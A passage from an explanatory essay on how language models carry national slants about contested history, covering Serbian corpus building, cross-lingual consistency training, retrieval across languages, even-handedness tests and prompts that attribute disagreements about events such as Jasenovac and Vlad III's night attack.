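These details are easy to record when a developer first collects a page and much harder to recover later, especially for copies on other websites. Recording them doesn't remove any slant by itself, and someone who knows the language still has to judge the sources.

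### Who decides what a national corpus contains?

Most of the people Antonijević Ubois interviewed wanted a model built for Serbian from Serbian texts. They complained that multilingual models learn the language only superficially, and that most of the available text is entertainment, casual conversation and daily news from the web. The largest open collection they described, Kišobran ("umbrella"), has about 23 billion words from several South Slavic languages, but only 7 to 9 billion of them are Serbian.

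Antonijević Ubois cites research in which models trained from scratch on one language outperformed multilingual ones, including a study from 2019, when models were far smaller. But better performance in Serbian doesn't mean a fairer account of history. A model trained only on Serbian text would have no Croatian or English accounts to offset the Serbian ones. One interviewee argued for Serbian training data because "what isn't in the data won't be in the model", but that also applies to the neighbours' accounts if they are left out.

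The mixture of languages in Kišobran may be an advantage for this purpose. Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian are so similar that a developer can include rival accounts without translating them. Separating the languages would repeat the split that helped to isolate Croatian Wikipedia's editors from their critics. However, a model trained on the mixture might use Croatian words or spellings when it writes Serbian.

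Very few people choose the documents. One interviewee's team failed to get government funding in 2021 and 2022, after a reviewer objected that Serbian was a small language and that everyone worked in English, but succeeded in 2023. Another interviewee asked for more women authors in a training corpus, but some colleagues thought the limits on money and computing power were more pressing. The ten interviewees included three mathematicians, two computational linguists and a librarian, but nobody described as a historian. Antonijević Ubois found them through contacts in a small field, so they may share more opinions than Serbian researchers in general.

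After the interviews, the Serbian government's technology office announced that it would work with some of the interviewees to develop a large language model for Serbian. A national project could draw on far more writers than Wikipedia's regular editors, including critics of past governments whose books are in libraries but not online. But a government office would have influence over which writers were included. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, whereas the project may be unable to release its corpus if publishers allow their books to be used only for training, and outsiders then couldn't check what it had left out.

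Even a place name can involve a political choice. Antonijević Ubois's paper refers to "Kosovo and Metohija", the name in Serbia's constitution. A footnote says that the territory declared independence in 2008 and that the United Nations doesn't recognize it as a state, but doesn't mention the many countries that do. An Albanian-speaking linguist from Kosovo would probably have written both passages differently, and a team of only Serbian researchers might not notice they were making a choice.

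A national project could reduce this risk by publishing a list of its sources, with the number of words from each, even if it can't publish the texts. It could also give historians from Croatia, Bosnia and Kosovo a say in which accounts of the 1990s to include. The Serbian government would probably have to agree to that, since its office is leading the work.

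## Can the slant be corrected in the model or its answers?

Developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language, and recent experiments show this works well for mathematics and simple facts. For contested history, though, the shared answer may just be the English one. Other corrections change the text a model is given before it answers, or tell it to explain who disagrees, without changing its weights.

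### Rewarding answers that agree

For Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, the starting point was 1,000 maths questions in English. The model translated the questions itself, then answered each one 32 times in every language. The researchers never gave it the correct answers. They rewarded each answer y with

log q(y),

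where q(y) is the share of a chosen set of answers that agree with y. The set can be the model's answers in the same language, in English, or in all the languages together.

Using all the languages together raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.2% to 76.9% on maths problems in English and ten other languages. The two smaller Qwen models gained 7.8 and 15.1 points. But accuracy fell in some languages, such as Swahili, where the middle-sized model dropped from 19.8% to 17.6%.

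Suppose a developer used this method on a question about a massacre. Before training, 90% of the model's answers in English and eight other languages include the claim that a local militia took part, but only 30% of its answers in the local language do. An answer in the local language would earn one of these rewards, with numbers closer to zero being better.

| Answers used for comparison | Says the militia took part | Says it didn't |
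|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| English only | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| All ten languages | −0.17 | −1.83 |

Comparing local answers only with one another would strengthen the local account, while the other two choices would push the model towards the English account. The rewards would be the same even if the militia's role were a myth that writers in eight other languages had copied from English.

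Agreement between answers is a useful sign of truth in mathematics because there are many ways to get a sum wrong, so wrong answers seldom match. It is less useful in history, where wrong answers often match because they can come from the same source. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. A developer would have to decide when two essays about a war give the same account before using the method on them.

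### How one account can spread to every language

A second method lets the developer choose which language changes most. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, used multiple-choice questions that already existed in parallel translations. Their training adjusts the probability of each answer in one language according to the probability of the same answer in the other. If translation is perfect, the ideal result is

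new p(y) ∝ p(y) × [p′(y)]^β,

where p is the original probability in the language being adjusted, p′ is the original probability in the other language, and β sets how much the other language counts. The researchers called a setting "English-anchored" when β was 0.1 for English and 10 for the other language.

Applied to the same invented massacre, the formula gives these probabilities that the model will say the militia took part.

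| Setting | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% |
| Equal weights | 79% | 79% |
| English-anchored | 89% | Over 99% |
| Anchored to the local language | Under 1% | 35% |

With equal weights, the language in which the model is more confident determines the answer. That often helps with ordinary knowledge. One Qwen model usually concentrated its probabilities on a single option when it was right and spread them out more when it was wrong. But a model may be confident about a war because every text it learned from in that language gives the same one-sided account.

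Real training changes less than the ideal formula would. In an experiment with English and Swahili, the English-anchored setting changed 18.73% of the model's English answers and 54.20% of its Swahili ones. Swahili accuracy rose by 4.24 points and English accuracy held steady. English accuracy fell by 4.80 points with equal weights and by 11.74 points with anchoring to Swahili. A developer who cares about overall accuracy therefore has a good reason to anchor to English, but that reason is unrelated to how English texts describe history.

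On questions about simple facts, such as capital cities, the method raised consistency with English answers by 12 to 17 points on a 100-point scale in the largest model tested from each of five model series. Accuracy in other languages rose by about as much. After training on 390 questions about school economics, a model also became about 11 points more consistent on average in subjects outside the training, such as anatomy and mathematics. Training without questions about history might therefore still change what a model says about history, though the experiment didn't test that.

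Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency could erase legitimate differences between cultures. An experiment by Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, supports the warning. They tried four methods of bringing languages closer together in a Google model and tested it in six languages. All four raised its average score on questions that have the same answer everywhere, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. But all four also lowered its score, by up to 3.4 points, on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which number to call in an emergency.

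Han and colleagues reduced this drawback by adjusting the model's middle layers for shared facts and its deeper layers for local ones, but they couldn't remove it. Contested history doesn't fit neatly into either group. The date Hungary lost Transylvania is the same in every language, but a Hungarian reader may reasonably want more about what the loss meant for Hungarians.

### Translating behind the scenes

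A company could also remove the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English and translating the answer back. Waight and colleagues argue that this, or extensive fine-tuning, would remove only "a visible symptom" of a government's influence. When they trained a model on scripted Chinese news, its English answers also became more favourable to China. Translating those answers into Chinese would give Chinese and English users the same slant, so auditors who compare languages would find no difference.

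Translation would sometimes help, because a model that has learned little in Khmer about a massacre could use what it learned in English. But the gains depend on how well the model translates. When Elhady and colleagues had Qwen models translate maths questions into English before solving them, average accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. In Swahili, the middle-sized model's accuracy fell from 19.8% to 11.4%.

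### What developers train and test for

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that post-training creates much of a model's slant. If so, developers can correct it there without changing the pretraining corpus. They compared seven open models before and after post-training, using scenarios in English, French and Chinese in which the model had to choose between two countries. The preferences appeared during post-training, and in six of the seven models they moved towards the developer's own country or region.

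This seems to conflict with the experiment on scripted news, which produced a slant through further pretraining. Both results could be right. A model that has only learned to predict text may choose almost at random when forced to pick between countries, even if it would continue an article about one of them in a slanted way. A general preference for a country also isn't the same as a false or partial account of its past, so post-training might remove the preference without correcting the account.

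Developers train models for political balance, but the best-documented test concerns American politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues where reasonable people disagree. Another is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal, but that distinction has little bearing on disputes such as which country should own Transylvania.

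To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite political sides. A model scores well if it gives both sides answers of similar depth, quality and helpfulness.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

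Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, although GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92% of a sample. The models also ran with different settings, which can affect the scores. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI has its own test and said in October 2025 that GPT-5 was less politically biased than the company's earlier models.

Anthropic acknowledges that its even-handedness test focused on current American debates and didn't assess international ones, but it still used the same 1,350 pairs in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, gives that model a score of 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also checked whether the new model refused harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but its description of the even-handedness test doesn't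 mention any languages.

The language of a conversation could matter, because Claude's manner changes with it. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, allowing for differences in what people asked and how they asked it. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, for instance by affirming users' ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

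If Claude treats history the same way, it may be less likely to object when a user repeats a national myth in Arabic than in English. The study covered subjective requests in general, so this is only a possibility. Anthropic doesn't know which features of the training data cause the differences. Its constitution, which describes Claude's values, doesn't specify how those values should vary by language.

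Auditors could adapt the paired requests to contested history by asking for one essay arguing that the Treaty of Trianon was unjust to Hungarians and another defending the treaty, each in Hungarian, Romanian and English. But a model could score well with six equally good essays that all contained the same false date. It could also score well by writing equally persuasive essays for and against calling Ratko Mladić a hero, even though he was convicted of genocide and the two positions shouldn't be treated equally.

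### Giving the model documents from several languages

Retrieval can supply an account that the model never learned or seldom uses. In a typical system, software converts the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, then selects the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. The model reads those documents before answering.

The main tests use BorderLines, the set of questions about disputed territories. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* added passages from 905 Wikipedia articles, with each passage labelled for relevance and for the side it supports. For a question about Ceuta, for example, the software could search in English, Spanish and Arabic and give the model the ten most relevant passages. Answers were most consistent when the software searched in all the languages concerned, while searching in only one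 made the bias worse.

Wikipedia's editions at least share a neutrality rule, whereas state media outlets openly compete. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* repeated the test with articles from state media, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1. The researchers gave each model either articles only from the country whose language the question was in or a pool of articles from every country with a claim. They also compared articles in local languages with articles in English for foreign readers.

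Articles from one country's outlets moved answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. With the English articles, Llama and Command-R had bias scores above 100, meaning they named the country in control more than twice as often in its own language as in the languages of the other claimants. This may be because English articles for foreigners promote a country's claims more strongly, or because English text influences the models more, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

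Pooling the articles made answers less biased and more consistent across languages in every model, but it made the English ones least accurate. State media reduced accuracy in 8 of 16 combinations of model, language and search method, and improved it in only 2. Searching Wikipedia improved accuracy in 7 of 8, though Wikipedia had an advantage because the correct answers came from there.

All four models are now old, and newer ones might weigh conflicting documents better. One way to help a model do this is to have it argue through the documents before it decides. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested this method on BorderLines. The method raised GPT-4o's agreement scores by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary retrieval. These scores measure how often the model's answers match the country in control and its own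 answers in other languages, not whether it describes both claims fairly.

The search can be one-sided too. Earlier research found that multilingual systems tend to favour documents in the language of the question or in languages with a lot of text. In 2019, a question in Croatian about Jasenovac might have brought up the Croatian Wikipedia article that called it a labour camp. But once editors had corrected the article, a system that searched the live page would have used the new version immediately, while a model that had learned the old version would need further training.

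### Asking for the disagreement instead of a verdict

Telling a model to be fair isn't enough to correct the slant. When Salnikov and colleagues asked models about disputed historical events, adding a sentence that requested an unbiased answer hardly changed GPT-4o mini's strong preference for the American viewpoint, and the effects on other models were small and inconsistent.

Naming the country behind each viewpoint had larger effects, but not always in the same direction. On disputes between the United States and China, the Russian model GigaChat chose the American viewpoint 71% of the time without country labels and 14% with them. With labels, it usually called both viewpoints equally correct. On disputes between Britain and the United States, labels raised GPT-4o mini's preference for the American viewpoint from 76% to 91%.

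A more specific instruction may work better. Creanga and colleagues extracted conflicting claims about Vlad the Impaler's night attack from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles. They asked a model to summarize the claims in four ways, and a separate copy of a language model scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Disagreement preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
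| Write a diplomatic report that both sides could accept | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the disagreement and say which source makes each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain request did badly because the model tried to settle the conflict, often by adopting one side's version. The other three scores are so close that it may not matter which of those instructions is used. The test covered only one event, and no historian checked the summaries. The researchers defined neutrality as describing the disagreement and attributing each claim without endorsing either side, which is almost what the last instruction asked for. A high score therefore shows that the model followed the instruction, but it doesn't show that readers from both countries would find the result fair.

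An invented answer that adopts the Romanian version might read:

> In 1462 Vlad III attacked Mehmed II's camp near Târgoviște by night and won a great victory over the Ottomans.

With the disagreement attributed, it could become:

In 1462 Vlad III led a night attack on Mehmed II's camp near Târgoviște. His men got into the camp, but the sultan survived. The Romanian Wikipedia article describes the attack as a victory, and the Turkish one as a failed attempt to kill the sultan. Which description fits better depends partly on what Vlad hoped to achieve.

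The second answer is longer, but it separates the events from the judgement. It also names two articles instead of claiming that "Romanians" or "Turks" believe something. Historians within a country often disagree, so a model that attributes a single opinion to each nation creates a new distortion.

This test gave the model both accounts. Without documents, the model has to recall the rival account from its training. It may be able to do this for a famous dispute, but if it is told to present both sides of a minor battle that only one community has written about, it might invent the second.

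### When both sides shouldn't get equal treatment

A model instructed to preserve every disagreement can end up presenting denial as a respectable opinion. Suppose it writes that some sources call Jasenovac an extermination camp and others call it a labour camp. Sources do say both things, but the sentence is misleading because it gives propaganda the same standing as the evidence of mass murder. A better answer states that the Ustasha killed tens of thousands of people there. If the user asks about the labour camp claim, the model can explain who made it and why historians reject it.

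Creanga and colleagues make a similar distinction between interpretation and fact. Whether a war was justified is a matter of interpretation, and a model can attribute the competing views. When sources contradict each other about a fact, such as the number of dead, the model should report the discrepancy rather than average the figures. It should also check the evidence, or it may give a demonstrably false claim the same weight as a sound one.

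Historians can be unsure of a number and still be sure that the event happened. For Jasenovac, a model should give the range of historians' estimates and leave out the deniers' much lower figures, which the old Croatian article included.

The same event can raise both settled and contested questions. A model shouldn't present the courts' finding of genocide at Srebrenica as one side's opinion. But it should describe the main positions on how much blame the Dutch peacekeepers deserve for failing to protect the town, because that is open to argument.

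Someone still has to decide which claims are settled. If this is left to the model, it may present a national myth as fact because most of its training text did. Developers could instead give it court judgments, archival records and work by historians from several countries, but choosing those sources raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for an audit. For well-documented atrocities, though, the evidence is strong enough that a developer can get the main facts right without settling every argument about the causes.

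### Choosing between the corrections

| Correction | What it changes | What it needs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for agreement | The model's answers in some or all languages | Matching questions and a way to compare answers | Errors that the languages share |
| Hidden translation | The language in which the model works out its answer | Accurate translation both ways | Any slant in the English answers |
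| Training for even-handedness | How the model treats opposing requests | Tests on local disputes, in the languages concerned | False or missing facts |
| Multilingual retrieval | The evidence the model reads before answering | Good sources in each language and a search that finds them | Slant in the documents, and in answers given without a search |
| Attributing the disagreement | How the model presents competing claims | Knowledge of both accounts, and a judgement about which facts are settled | What the model learned in training |

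Retrieval and attribution are better for contested history because users can see where a claim came from and check it. They also work well together, since a chatbot could search in Romanian and Turkish, establish what the sources agree on, and attribute the rest. Training for agreement is more useful for dates, places and other settled facts, provided somebody has checked the answer it spreads.

Changes to the training text can supply material that these corrections can't. If only one community has written about the destruction of a village, searching in ten languages may return ten translations of that community's account. The model could then identify that account as the only source it found.
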